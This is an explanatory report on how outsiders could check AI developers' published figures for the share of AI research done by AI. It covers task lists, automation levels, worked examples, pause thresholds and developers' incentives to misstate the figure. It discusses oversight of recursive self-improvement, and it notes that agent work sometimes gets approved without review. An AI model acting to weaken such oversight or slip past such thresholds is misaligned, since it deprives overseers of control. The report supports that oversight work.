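# Verifying developer-reported shares of AI research done by AI

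## What an AI share of research is and why someone would check it

An AI share of research is the fraction of a developer's AI research that the developer says AI does, under some stated definition. AI research here means everything a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind does to build and improve its models: choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments, analysing results and deciding what to train. Developers have begun to publish such figures. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its AI model, Claude, "leads" 26 percent of this work (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026).

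If AI does more of the work of building AI, progress may become too fast for people to supervise. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. A developer might therefore publish the share of its AI research done by AI, and slow down or stop when that share reaches a certain level. At present the developer both chooses what to count and does the counting, so anyone relying on the figure has to check it.

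### From an idea to a training run

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model could learn as much from less computing power if the team selected the training text differently. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides such research into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI now takes part in all four, to differing degrees.

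The first job is to judge whether the idea deserves an experiment. Chan and colleagues cite an early test in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, the standard tests of model ability, and sometimes beat human experts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, with data up to May 2026, reports a test based on real research work. The company took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and had a separate Claude model judge whether the model or the human proposed the better next step. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64 percent. But the company had picked these moments because the human chose badly, and on 127 others where the human's move was strong, the judge preferred the model only about 20 percent of the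 time.

Designing the experiment means writing code and assembling data, and AI now writes most of the code. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Running the experiment means spreading it over many machines and watching for failures, which AI also helps to fix. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, and it found the debugging setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days. After the runs, AI also helps make charts and look for patterns across the results.

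The last step in our example is deciding whether the new selection of text works and whether to use it in the next large training run. In May 2026 Anthropic still considered humans better at this kind of judgment, which includes judging which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach. One of its experiments shows how small the human part can become. The company gave a group of agents (AI models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor) the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment.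 The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so the experiment is better evidence that agents can do this work than that the work was useful.

### Share and speed-up

To turn all this into a number, a developer needs a task basket, the fixed list of tasks over which it calculates the share. Give each task *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, and let *a*ᵢ be 1 if AI does the task by the chosen standard and 0 if it does not. Then

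AI share = Σ *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

The weights might be working hours, money, or 1 for every task, and the standard might be strict or lax. These choices can change the share a lot. Anthropic published two AI shares within a few months of each other, 80 percent for code and 26 percent for research work. They do not conflict, because they count different things by different standards.

A speed-up is how many times faster research advances than it did in some earlier period, or than it would without AI. Unlike an AI share, it doesn't indicate who does the work. Chan and colleagues make the same distinction, with one set of metrics for the extent of automation and another for AI progress.

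The share of research done by AI can change independently of the speed of research. For example, a team spends five working days writing code for each experiment and five on everything else, and its chips can finish one experiment every ten days. AI then takes over all the coding. Weighted by the hours people used to spend, the AI share rises from 0 to 50 percent, but the chips still finish one experiment every ten days, so the speed-up is 1, meaning no change. The next year, the company doubles the team's chips and keeps the division of labour the same. Results now arrive twice as often, a speed-up of 2 over the earlier period, while the AI share stays at 50 percent.

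Even where chips are plentiful, the work left to people limits the gain. Engineers use a formula for this, Amdahl's law. If AI takes over a fraction *p* of the original working time and does that part *k* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

provided the steps follow one another and the human part takes as long as before. With *p* at one half, the speed-up can never exceed 2, however fast the AI. Anthropic has met the effect in its own offices, where a flood of new code turned human code review into a bottleneck.

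### Why a share might trigger a pause

A pause threshold is a measured value at which a developer has promised to slow or stop, or at which a rule would require it to. Anthropic argues that a credible pause needs agreement on what triggers it, what ends it, and who judges.

A share suits that job partly because it is easy to state. A legislator can write "half" into a law, and a journalist can explain it. A share also rises well before automation is complete. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that Anthropic's figure rose from below 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent by August, when none of the measured work yet ran entirely without people. A speed-up may give less notice, because the pace of research need not change until the last bottleneck is removed, and then it may change quickly.

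The drawback is that the developer holds all the data: the list of tasks, the records of who did them and the logs of what the models did. A company that would have to stop work if the share reached a certain level has an incentive to report a lower one. Inviting outsiders in only partly solves this. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to extensive non-public data when it studied how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was estimating a speed-up rather than a share, but the developer would also own the records behind a share, and public readers would have the same trouble checking it.

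### What the proposed triggers measure

In March 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, published one of the more definite proposals, *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson 2025). It sets the danger line at AI that could make a developer's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Software progress here means getting more out of the same hardware through better algorithms, data, prompts and tools. If the computing power needed to train a given model halved every twelve months in 2020–23, it would halve every four months at three times the speed, falling to an eighth in a year.

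Davidson proposes that developers pause before that line if either of two warning signs appears, unless they already have strong protective measures, such as security against state-sponsored theft and outside sign-off on major decisions. The first sign is that "AI has already doubled the pace of software progress", which Davidson defines as three years' worth of progress at the old pace within 18 months, plausibly because of AI. The second is that "AI can autonomously perform many AI R&D (research and development) tasks", enough that a threefold pace might soon follow. This second sign is a capability rather than a speed-up, so it depends on what a model can do under test, whether or not anyone has put it to work. Davidson includes it because progress might accelerate so abruptly that a developer would go from double to triple speed with almost no time to react. A developer might, for instance,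 set ten research tasks and argue that a model unable to do five of them will not change the pace much.

Davidson's note uses a share in its reasoning but not in its trigger. Davidson estimates that a threefold pace would probably require AI to automate more than 75 percent of research tasks. The estimate is plausible, since Amdahl's law gives a minimum of two thirds for the same speed-up. But a high share doesn't imply a threefold pace, because a developer can reach a high share and gain very little speed, as the team with too few chips showed.

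The following month, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) set out two thresholds that came from a workshop of 20 experts. Threshold One is the point at which "AI agents automate most internal research and engineering". A developer has crossed it if giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. This is not the same as a share above 50 percent, though the wording suggests one. If losing the agents would cut output by 40 percent and losing half the staff would cut it by 30 percent, the developer is over the threshold, whatever fraction of tasks the agents perform. The test compares productivity losses, which makes it closer to a speed-up than to a share, and it requires estimating the developer's output in two hypothetical situations, one without the agents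 and one with half the staff.

Threshold Two is the capability of AI agents to "dramatically accelerate improvement in catastrophic capabilities". The agents would have to do this quickly (within a year, for example), with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with no more help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give. Clymer and colleagues attach safeguards to both thresholds. These include promptly disclosing dangers to the home government, but they don't include a pause. They call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

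The third text is a policy in force. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. Its threshold for automated research has two branches, and either is enough. The first is a capability: Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five. The second is a speed-up, "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that probably have to do with automating AI research. Anthropic would find this branch met where two things hold:

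1. The company must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in the overall capabilities of AI. It compares this with the rate it would otherwise expect and also with the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D".
2. It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to AI taking over research or engineering work, and not to more staff or more chips, so that a continuing trend would probably bring still greater acceleration.

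Doubling the rate of progress is harder than it may look. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives a gain of 81 times, not 18. Anthropic clarified in an April 2026 revision that doubling what each researcher produces is not enough. In the July revision, it clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress were far faster than it would be without AI. A developer could therefore report a very high AI share of research, and even a large speed-up over a world without AI, and remain below the threshold.

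Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop work either. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but cannot yet argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its comparable competitors can make such an argument, and its own precautions fall short of theirs. Elsewhere it says only that it would strongly consider a pause. This matters now because Anthropic declared in November 2026, based on expected progress, that it had met the threshold (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

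The one rule in force among these texts does not use an AI share, and neither do the proposals of Davidson or of Clymer and colleagues. Legislation may change this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, proposes "speed limits" against full recursive self-improvement, but he presents them as an early outline of a possible law. For now, a share is worth checking mainly as evidence. Under Anthropic's policy, it bears on whether automation plausibly caused an acceleration and on how far the models are from replacing the research staff. If a developer or a government made a share a trigger in its own right, an error of a few points could decide whether work stops.

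### The order of the check

The checker first establishes which tasks the share covers, how each is weighted, and how much of a task AI must do before it counts. The share can't be tested until this definition is fixed. Next, the checker considers why and how the developer might misstate the figure, to decide what to examine most closely. The checker then recomputes the share from the developer's task records.

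A share calculated correctly from bad records is still wrong, so the checker compares the result with three other sources: the usage logs, read together with the code history; the accounts of computing power and spending; and staff testimony. The usage logs show what staff and agents asked the models to do and what the models did. The checker uses several sources because, as Chan and colleagues explain, no single metric tracks automation perfectly, but the strengths of one can offset the weaknesses of another. The checker then decides whether the developer is above or below the threshold and reports the finding, with its margin of error, to whoever can act on it.

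## Deciding what counts as work done by AI

To calculate the share of its research done by AI, a developer must choose what unit to count, how much weight to give each unit, how much of a task AI must do before the task counts, where research ends and other work begins, and whether to keep the same set of tasks from one report to the next. A developer can abuse these choices, but they change the share by tens of percentage points even when everyone is honest.

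### Epoch AI's task list

Economists usually study automation by breaking jobs down into tasks. Their standard tool is O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of about 1,000 occupations, but it is far too coarse for AI research. The closest occupation, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", has 15 tasks. The first, analysing problems and developing solutions "involving computer hardware and software", fits nearly everything an AI engineer does.

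Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a finer list of tasks for this one kind of work. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, drew up more than sixty tasks from the literature and their own brainstorming. They call the list a first attempt, and published it in a newsletter that Epoch AI keeps for its authors' personal views. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a glossary entry on the proposal, gives its six phases as deciding on a question, designing an experiment, building the code and data for it, running it, analysing the results and communicating them to colleagues. The four stages of Chan and colleagues include much of the same work, but they put building under design and leave out communication.

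Each phase is divided into smaller groups of tasks. "Run", for example, has three: watching training runs and rescuing the ones that go wrong, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the service that answers users stable. A task is split whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. Tasks that call for "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, are split more finely because people disagree about how well AI will do them. Sorting the tasks by stage of model development was considered and rejected, partly because writing experiment code would then appear in several stages. A share calculated that way would count the same work more than once.

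Each task on the list has an automation level from 0 to 5 (AL0 to AL5), which rates how far current AI automates it. The examples in the table are illustrative and don't come from Epoch AI.

| Level | Who does the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | People; AI adds nothing | Research leads meet to divide scarce chips between two projects |
| AL1 | People, with AI as an occasional convenience | A researcher choosing a question asks a model for related papers |
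| AL2 | Mostly people; AI speeds up parts, and a person reviews everything | An engineer writes experiment code, accepts some suggested lines and checks each one |
| AL3 | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | A researcher has a model compute one comparison after another, then works out what they mean together |
| AL4 | AI completes most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | An engineer asks an agent to find out why a training job crashes, and approves its fix |
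| AL5 | AI, from start to finish, with little or no human involvement | An agent watches a training run overnight and restarts it after failures, and nobody checks |

The authors admit that their ratings are quite subjective. They rated types of task by their own judgement of what AI can do, whereas a developer has to grade the particular jobs its staff and agents did. Even so, the proposal has become the closest thing to a common vocabulary. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses the levels for its 26 percent figure, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the task list.

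### One week and five shares

The table covers one week of work by an invented team. Hours are given as human-equivalent hours, the time a skilled person would need for the task without AI.

| Work | Tasks | Hours per task | Total hours | Tasks AI led (AL4) | Tasks AI mostly did under close direction (AL3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60 | 1 | 60 | 50 | 8 |
| Analysis | 30 | 2 | 60 | 12 | 15 |
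| Design and decisions | 10 | 8 | 80 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | | 200 | 62 | 26 |

AI led 62 of the 100 tasks. Those tasks account for 50 × 1 + 12 × 2 + 0 × 8 = 74 of the 200 hours, or 37 percent. If the 26 tasks at AL3 count as well, the share by count rises to 88 percent. They add 8 × 1 + 15 × 2 + 3 × 8 = 62 hours, which raises the share by hours to 136 of 200, or 68 percent. No task ran without a person, so the fully autonomous share is 0 percent by either measure.

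Now suppose the developer has promised to pause at 50 percent.

| Definition | AI share | Against a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AL4 and above, by count | 62% | 12 points over |
| AL4 and above, by hours | 37% | 13 points under |
| AL3 and above, by count | 88% | 38 points over |
| AL3 and above, by hours | 68% | 18 points over |
| AL5 only, by either weight | 0% | 50 points under |

Under three definitions the team would have to stop its work, and under two it could continue, even though nobody disputes the facts about the week. Errors in the records would have to be large to make as much difference. Raising the share from 37 to 50 percent would require misgrading 26 hours of work, more than a third of the hours AI led. A checker should therefore settle the definition before looking for errors in the data.

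### The unit

Lines of code are the easiest unit to count, because the software that stores a company's code already records who or what wrote each line. If every coding task in the example produces the same amount of code, AI's share by lines is 50 of 60, or 83 percent. That figure covers less than a third of the week's hours. Counting lines also inflates AI's share if a model writes three lines where a person would write one.

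Even within code, AI's share depends heavily on which lines count. Anthropic put Claude's share of the code it merged at more than 80 percent, while the technology site The Decoder put it at over 90 percent in a headline. Both figures can be right if the higher one includes scripts that people use once and throw away.

Thomas Kwa (2026), writing at METR, uses line counts to estimate how much coding agents speed up research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. But if the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Even if the estimate is right,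 it doesn't give the share of research done by AI.

Hours make sense as a way to weight tasks by how long a person would have needed to do them. Counting the hours agents run would soon make AI appear to do nearly all the work, because agents run in parallel and overnight, and it would give a slow agent more credit than a fast one. Counting only the hours people work would understate AI's share, because tasks led by AI take up almost none of those hours.

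A developer could also count decisions, the unit that comes closest to measuring who controls the research. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how far companies use AI in high-stakes decisions. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Measured in decisions, its AI share would have been close to zero, even though its agents could then carry out well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. But nobody knows how many decisions people make in a week of research. An engineer writing a data filter makes dozens, and most go unrecorded.

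The remaining unit is the task. Teams already assign work by task, and a task can cover a decision as well as a piece of code. But a count of tasks depends on how finely the developer divides the work. If the team records each eight-hour design task as eight one-hour tasks, the week has 170 tasks, and AI's share by count falls from 62 to 36 percent. Grading whole kinds of work instead of individual tasks changes the figure again. AI led most of the coding, so all 60 hours of coding would count as AI's work and nothing else would, giving 30 percent by hours. Grading individual tasks is better where the records allow it, because a grade for a whole kind of work hides gradual change and then jumps.

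A developer can also publish figures in several units and let readers compare them. OpenAI's second report under the same name, from November 2026, covers lines of code, experiments and researchers' use of time under separate headings. This is more informative than a single figure, but one measure must still determine whether a pause threshold has been met.

### The weight

Weighting every task equally requires no estimates, so two people with the same list will get the same answer. But it counts fixing a typo as much as designing an experiment. Since AI tends to take over small, well-defined tasks first, a plain count will usually overstate how much work AI has taken on.

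Human-equivalent hours correct for this. They are also the right input for Amdahl's law, where *p* is a fraction of the original working time. In the example, AI leads 37 percent of the hours, so the speed-up could not exceed 1 / (1 − 0.37), or about 1.6, even if AI's part took no time. Using the 62 percent by count instead would overstate this limit as 2.6.

The drawback is that somebody has to estimate how long a person would have taken, often for work that people no longer do. One method is to ask a model. Anthropic had Claude estimate human completion times for a set of software engineering tasks, then compared the results with people's own estimates and with tracked times. It found the accuracy promising, but noted that a model lacks information about the user's expertise, way of working and constraints. Good timings are also easiest to find for coding, while AI's share depends heavily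 on the tasks that are hardest to time. If a design task in the example takes a person four hours instead of eight, the share rises from 37 to 46 percent.

People also disagree about how much of their time a task takes up. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers what would follow if AI could carry out a well-defined experiment, such as replacing one component of a model and testing the result. One said it would automate 60 percent of their time, while another said it would save hours or days in a project of several months. A developer should therefore collect data on hours from many people over a long period, since one team's habits can be far from typical.

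Owen's interviews also contain the best argument for weighting by value. The researchers described planning and forming hypotheses as vital but quick, and coding and debugging as similarly important but slow. Weighting by hours gives good judgement little weight because it takes little time. If an hour of design in the example is worth three hours of anything else, the AI-led share drops to 74 of 360 weighted hours, or 21 percent, and the share at AL3 and above drops to 51 percent, just over the threshold.

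Prices for such work are hard to find, though. In a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Anthropic estimated the value of tasks by comparing them with freelance job postings. That works for building a website, but nobody hires a freelancer to decide what a leading AI company should train next. The estimated value of the typical task also rose by about 25 percent in seven months, so a developer would have to keep revising its weights. In its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic instead weights tasks by their importance to the job and by how often Claude succeeds at them.

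Hours are the better measure for a threshold. An outsider can test an estimate of hours by timing people on the same task, but no similar test exists for the value of a research decision. A developer that reports hours should still show design and decision work separately, because a small change there may matter more than a large one in coding.

### The level that counts

AL5 is the strictest cut-off and the closest to the danger people have in mind, which is AI improving AI without human involvement. It leaves little room for dispute about what counts, except when someone has approved work without looking at it. But it gives a late warning, because a company could hand nearly all its research to AI and still report a share of zero, as long as a person approved each result.

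AL3 gives the earliest warning, but it is a loose definition of "done by AI". At that level a researcher still makes the decisions and puts the pieces together, and most people would say they did the work with a lot of help. A pause triggered at 50 percent under this definition could stop a company whose staff still direct every step.

AL4 lies between them and fits ordinary speech best. If a colleague completed most of a task from a general request, people would say the colleague did it. But AL4 is hard to separate from AL3, because "large chunks under close direction" and "most of the task end to end" can describe the same work. In the example, 62 of the 200 hours fall just below AL4. A definition needs a test that two graders can apply to a record and agree on. For instance, it could require that the agent received a goal without a list of steps and returned a finished result before anyone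 told it what to do next. Any such test will misclassify some jobs, but it will do so consistently.

Partial credit would make the cut-off less sharp. Five of Owen's eight researchers wanted tests of AI research ability to allow for partial automation as well as tasks finished end to end. If tasks at AL3 get half credit, the share in the example is (74 + 31) / 200, or 52.5 percent by hours, just over the threshold. But the choice of half is arbitrary, and with a weight of 0.4 the share would be 49 percent. Publishing the hours at every level is more useful, because readers can then apply any cut-off they like.

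The grade should also depend on whether the team used the work. If an agent leads a task but a person throws the result away and starts again, the person did the task. The simplest rule is to grade the version the team used. This excludes failed attempts from the share, which suits a measure of who does the research, but a measure of total agent activity should include them.

### The boundary and the basket

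Chan and colleagues explicitly count safety and security research as part of AI research. Epoch AI's list goes further by including the work of keeping the service for users running. Counting this upkeep can move a share across a threshold. If the team in the example also has 100 hours of upkeep a week and AI leads 80 of them, the AI-led share by hours rises from 37 to 51 percent, although the research has not changed. Leaving work out can also move the share across a threshold. If the company instead excludes design and decisions by classing them as management, AI leads 74 of the remaining 120 hours, or 62 percent.

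A wide boundary makes it harder for a developer to hide inconvenient work by placing it outside the count, but it also includes many routine operations. A narrow boundary focuses more closely on the concern about AI building its successor, but it leads to disputes over engineers who support both research and products. The share is meant to track the building of models, so it should exclude work that only serves customers and include decisions about what to train, however senior the people who make them. Outsiders can check a boundary more easily if it is defined by named teams rather than by the purpose of the work. However, a reorganisation can then change the share, so the developer should report what work moved across the boundary.

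The basket raises a similar problem over time. If the task list changes every quarter, a reader can't tell whether AI took on more work or the company rewrote the list. But a fixed list eventually describes a job that nobody does. Chan and colleagues expect people to spend more time verifying that AI has designed and run experiments correctly, and a basket from before that change would not include those tasks. Denain, Kwon and Ho raise the more serious possibility that future AI will advance by routes quite unlike human research, which a list of human tasks would miss completely.

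Statistical offices face the same difficulty with consumer prices, because people stop buying some goods and start buying others. They hold a basket fixed for a period and then replace it, with an overlap in which they calculate both. A developer could do likewise: freeze the basket for a year, then publish one quarter under the old list and the new. The overlap shows how much of any jump came from the change of list. For a fixed basket, let *H*ₖ be the hours that work of kind *k* took in the starting period, and *f*ₖ the fraction of that kind AI leads now. Then

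AI share = Σ *H*ₖ*f*ₖ / Σ *H*ₖ

With the example week as the starting period, *H* is 60, 60 and 80, and *f* is 50/60, 12/30 and 0, which gives 37 percent as before. The two methods produce different figures once the amount of each kind of work changes.

### Hard cases

If an engineer approves an agent's change without reading it, the record shows a human approval, which suggests AL4. But AL4 requires a person to supervise and correct the work. It is better to grade tasks by the review that took place, so a task approved without review counts as AL5. If this happened with 20 of the 50 coding tasks AI led, the autonomous share would be 20 percent by count and 10 percent by hours, and the AI-led share would not change. Engineers face pressure to approve changes unread wherever human review is the bottleneck, as it is at Anthropic.

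The rule takes a lot of work to apply because it needs evidence of review, such as comments, requested changes or the time between submission and approval. In these records, an expert who reviews quickly can look the same as someone who never opened the file. Staff who know the rule can also leave a token comment. A checker can address these problems by asking reviewers to explain a few of the changes they approved.

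AI also does work that nobody would have done otherwise. Suppose that a year later agents have become so cheap that the team runs 600 coding tasks a week instead of 60. AI leads 590 of them and people still do ten, as before. The analysis and design work hasn't changed. With current hours as weights, AI leads 614 of 740, or 83 percent. With the fixed basket, *f* for coding rises to 590/600 and the share is 41.5 percent. The team is therefore far above a 50 percent threshold under the first method but still below it under the second.

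The fixed basket is the better rule here, because 540 extra small tasks do not mean that AI has taken over most of the team's research. But it will hide much of the change if the extra experiments are valuable and AI turns out to speed up research by running huge numbers of cheap experiments. A developer should therefore report the volume of work at each level next to the share.

Another difficulty is that researchers stop thinking of coding as part of their work once agents write the code, so a developer that builds its task list by asking them will leave coding out. If the 50 coding tasks AI led are dropped from the example, AI leads 24 of the remaining 150 hours, so its success at coding lowers its share from 37 to 16 percent. The remedy is to keep a task on the list after people stop doing it, counted at the hours it had in the starting period. Those hours become less certain each year,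 as fewer people remember how long the task took by hand.

Checking what agents produce is new work that needs its own counting rule. If the team spends 40 hours a week on checking and lists it as separate human tasks, the AI share falls from 37 percent to 31 percent (74 of 240 hours). It makes more sense to count checking as part of the task being checked, since AL4 already assumes that a person supervises. The share then leaves out a growing part of people's working day, so the developer should publish the hours spent checking as a separate figure.

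A compiler turns the code that programmers write into instructions a chip can carry out, which people once did by hand. It runs without supervision, and hardly anyone reads what it produces. Chan and colleagues compare AI tools for overseeing research to higher-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intended. If every automated step counted as AI work, the AI share of programming would have been close to 100 percent decades ago. A definition should therefore name a starting date and give no weight in the basket to work that ordinary tools already did by then.

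Such a date is arbitrary, and it won't settle every case. An agent may write a script that checks the data every night without using a model. Writing the script should count once as AI work, and the nightly runs should count as equipment, like a compiler's. Otherwise one afternoon of coding would add to the AI share for years. A checker will also find old tools that now contain a model, such as a code editor whose suggestions once came from fixed rules. The grade should depend on what the tool does now, so someone has to keep track of updates.

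### What to fix in advance

A definition that a developer can be held to should fix the following before anyone calculates a share:

1. **The task.** What counts as one task, when to split or merge tasks, and whether the grades apply to single jobs or to kinds of work.
2. **The weight.** Where the estimates of hours come from, which period they describe, and who may change them.
3. **The level.** The lowest level that counts, a written test for its border with the level below, and the credit, if any, for partial automation.
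4. **The review.** What evidence shows that a person examined the work, and which level applies without it.
5. **Failed work and checking.** Which version of a task to grade after a restart, and where the hours of checking go.
6. **The boundary.** The teams and projects inside it, with a decision on safety research, customer service, management and outside contractors.
7. **The basket.** Its starting date, how long it stays frozen, what happens to tasks that people no longer do, and how long the old and new lists overlap.
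8. **Older tools.** The date before which automation counts as equipment, and the treatment of scripts that agents write.
9. **The period.** How many weeks the figure covers. With two fewer design tasks, the example's 37 percent would be 40.
10. **The graders.** Who assigns the levels, how many tasks a second person grades independently, and who decides when they disagree.
11. **The threshold.** Its value under this same definition, and whether a single reading above it is enough.

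## Why a developer might misstate the share, and how

Even when a definition settles all of these points, the developer still assesses its own work and may want a particular answer. The answer it wants depends mostly on how close the developer is to a threshold.

### When a high share pays

A developer whose share is far below any threshold may have reason to overstate it, because a high share is good advertising. A company that sells coding agents can cite their use in its own laboratory as proof that they work. A high share also helps with recruiting, since researchers like to work where the tools are best. Chan and colleagues expect companies with strong results on tests of AI research ability to publish them voluntarily for marketing and recruiting, and warn that weak results may go unreported.

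Developers also have an incentive to report a high share to investors. Anthropic published its 80 percent figure for code in June 2026, about a week after it confidentially filed for a stock market listing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reports that the timing made some observers wonder whether the company was stirring up hype. The timing is weak evidence of a motive and no evidence that the figure was wrong. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reviews the registration statement that the company must file before selling shares to the US public. He concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Shareholders in a company with that plan would see a rising share of research done by AI as a sign that the plan is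 working.

### When a low share pays

Near a threshold that would require it to stop, a developer instead has reason to understate the share. Stopping delays the next model while the bills continue. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. Stopping also helps any rival that keeps going. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in February 2026 that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models while competitors pressed ahead. A developer might also report a low share to avoid alarming the public. Chan and colleagues note that evidence of AI outperforming people at AI research could raise fears of unemployment or of an uncontrollable intelligence explosion.

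Kaplan was explaining why Anthropic had dropped a promise never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. A developer that sets its own threshold can likewise drop it openly, without falsifying anything. Developers are therefore most tempted to understate the share when someone else sets the threshold, or when publicly abandoning their own would be embarrassing. No rule yet depends on an AI share, so developers today have more reason to exaggerate it than to understate it, though a law that set a numerical threshold would change that.

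A developer could also give investors a larger figure and a regulator a smaller one, and both would be true if they used different definitions. IT之家 reports that Anthropic published a figure of 26 percent for the work that Claude "leads" and more than 90 percent for the work on which it at least "collaborates". The checker should collect every figure the developer has given anyone for the period and find out which definition each one uses.

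### What pulls towards accuracy

Investors can sue over a registration statement that is false or misleading on a point that matters to them, so companies write these documents carefully. Anthropic's has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. It includes a warning that the company's own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

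Securities law guards better against overstating the share than against understating it. It protects shareholders, who lose money when a company turns out to be less advanced than it said. If a company understates the share of its research done by AI to avoid a stop, its shareholders may gain until someone finds out. The law also does little about a figure based on a lax definition if the company discloses the definition.

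Staff are harder to fool. According to IFP, a US think tank, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a July 2026 letter asking the government to help build ways to control the pace of automated AI research. People worried enough to sign might well object to a false figure. But most employees see only their own team's work, and few would know whether the company-wide total was right. They also risk their jobs by speaking up, which is one reason IFP wants Congress to pass whistleblower protections.

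Regular publication also discourages misstatement. Anthropic has promised to keep publishing its measures, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). A developer that falsifies one report must make the next one consistent with it and with whatever outsiders have since learned. If it gets caught, readers will doubt its other figures, including those it uses to sell its products.

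A developer that wants a slowdown has reasons both to report the share accurately and to overstate it. Anthropic has said that it would support a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier" in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Companies will sign such an agreement only if they trust each other's numbers, so a developer that wants one should value a reputation for honesty. But it also has some reason to make automation look further along than it is, because alarm builds support for a slowdown. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of using safety to hold back its rivals, which the company denies.

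### A simple model of deterrence

Let *G* be what a developer gains by staying below the threshold, *p* the chance that somebody detects a false report, and *F* the penalty if they do. Understating pays when

*G* > *p* × *F*

Suppose crossing the threshold means a six-week stop. For scale, Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. The numbers that follow are invented. The developer's next model would bring in an extra $250 million a week after costs, so a six-week delay would cost it $1.5 billion. The developer estimates a 10 percent chance of detection and a penalty of $5 billion in fines, lawsuits and lost customers. The expected penalty is therefore $500 million, a third of what the developer would gain by avoiding the delay, so it would expect to profit from understating the share.

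To remove the temptation to understate, a regulator could raise the penalty to $15 billion or the chance of detection to 30 percent. Raising the chance of detection is probably easier, since courts and legislators are reluctant to impose fines that could ruin a company. If detection comes early enough to force the full stop as well, the developer pays the fine and also loses its gain. Understating is then profitable only when (1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *F*, and a detection chance of about 23 percent is enough to deter it.

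The gain from misstating the share depends heavily on what competitors do. The $1.5 billion covers only delayed sales. If customers move to a rival during those six weeks and stay there, the loss could be several times larger. Each company would lose less by reporting honestly if an agreement required them all to stop together.

Larger lies are more likely to be detected. A developer at 51 percent needs to hide only a couple of points, which could pass as a difference of opinion about grading, while one at 70 percent has to misgrade a fifth of its research. The most likely misstatement is therefore a small one by a developer whose true share is just above the threshold. Since shares tend to rise, that developer will have to understate its share by more the next quarter.

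The model treats the company as a single decision-maker, but an executive whose bonus depends on launching an AI model may gain from a false figure even when the company as a whole does not. Requiring a named officer to sign the report and accept personal liability for it puts some of the penalty on the person who decides what to report.

### Ways to move the figure without changing the work

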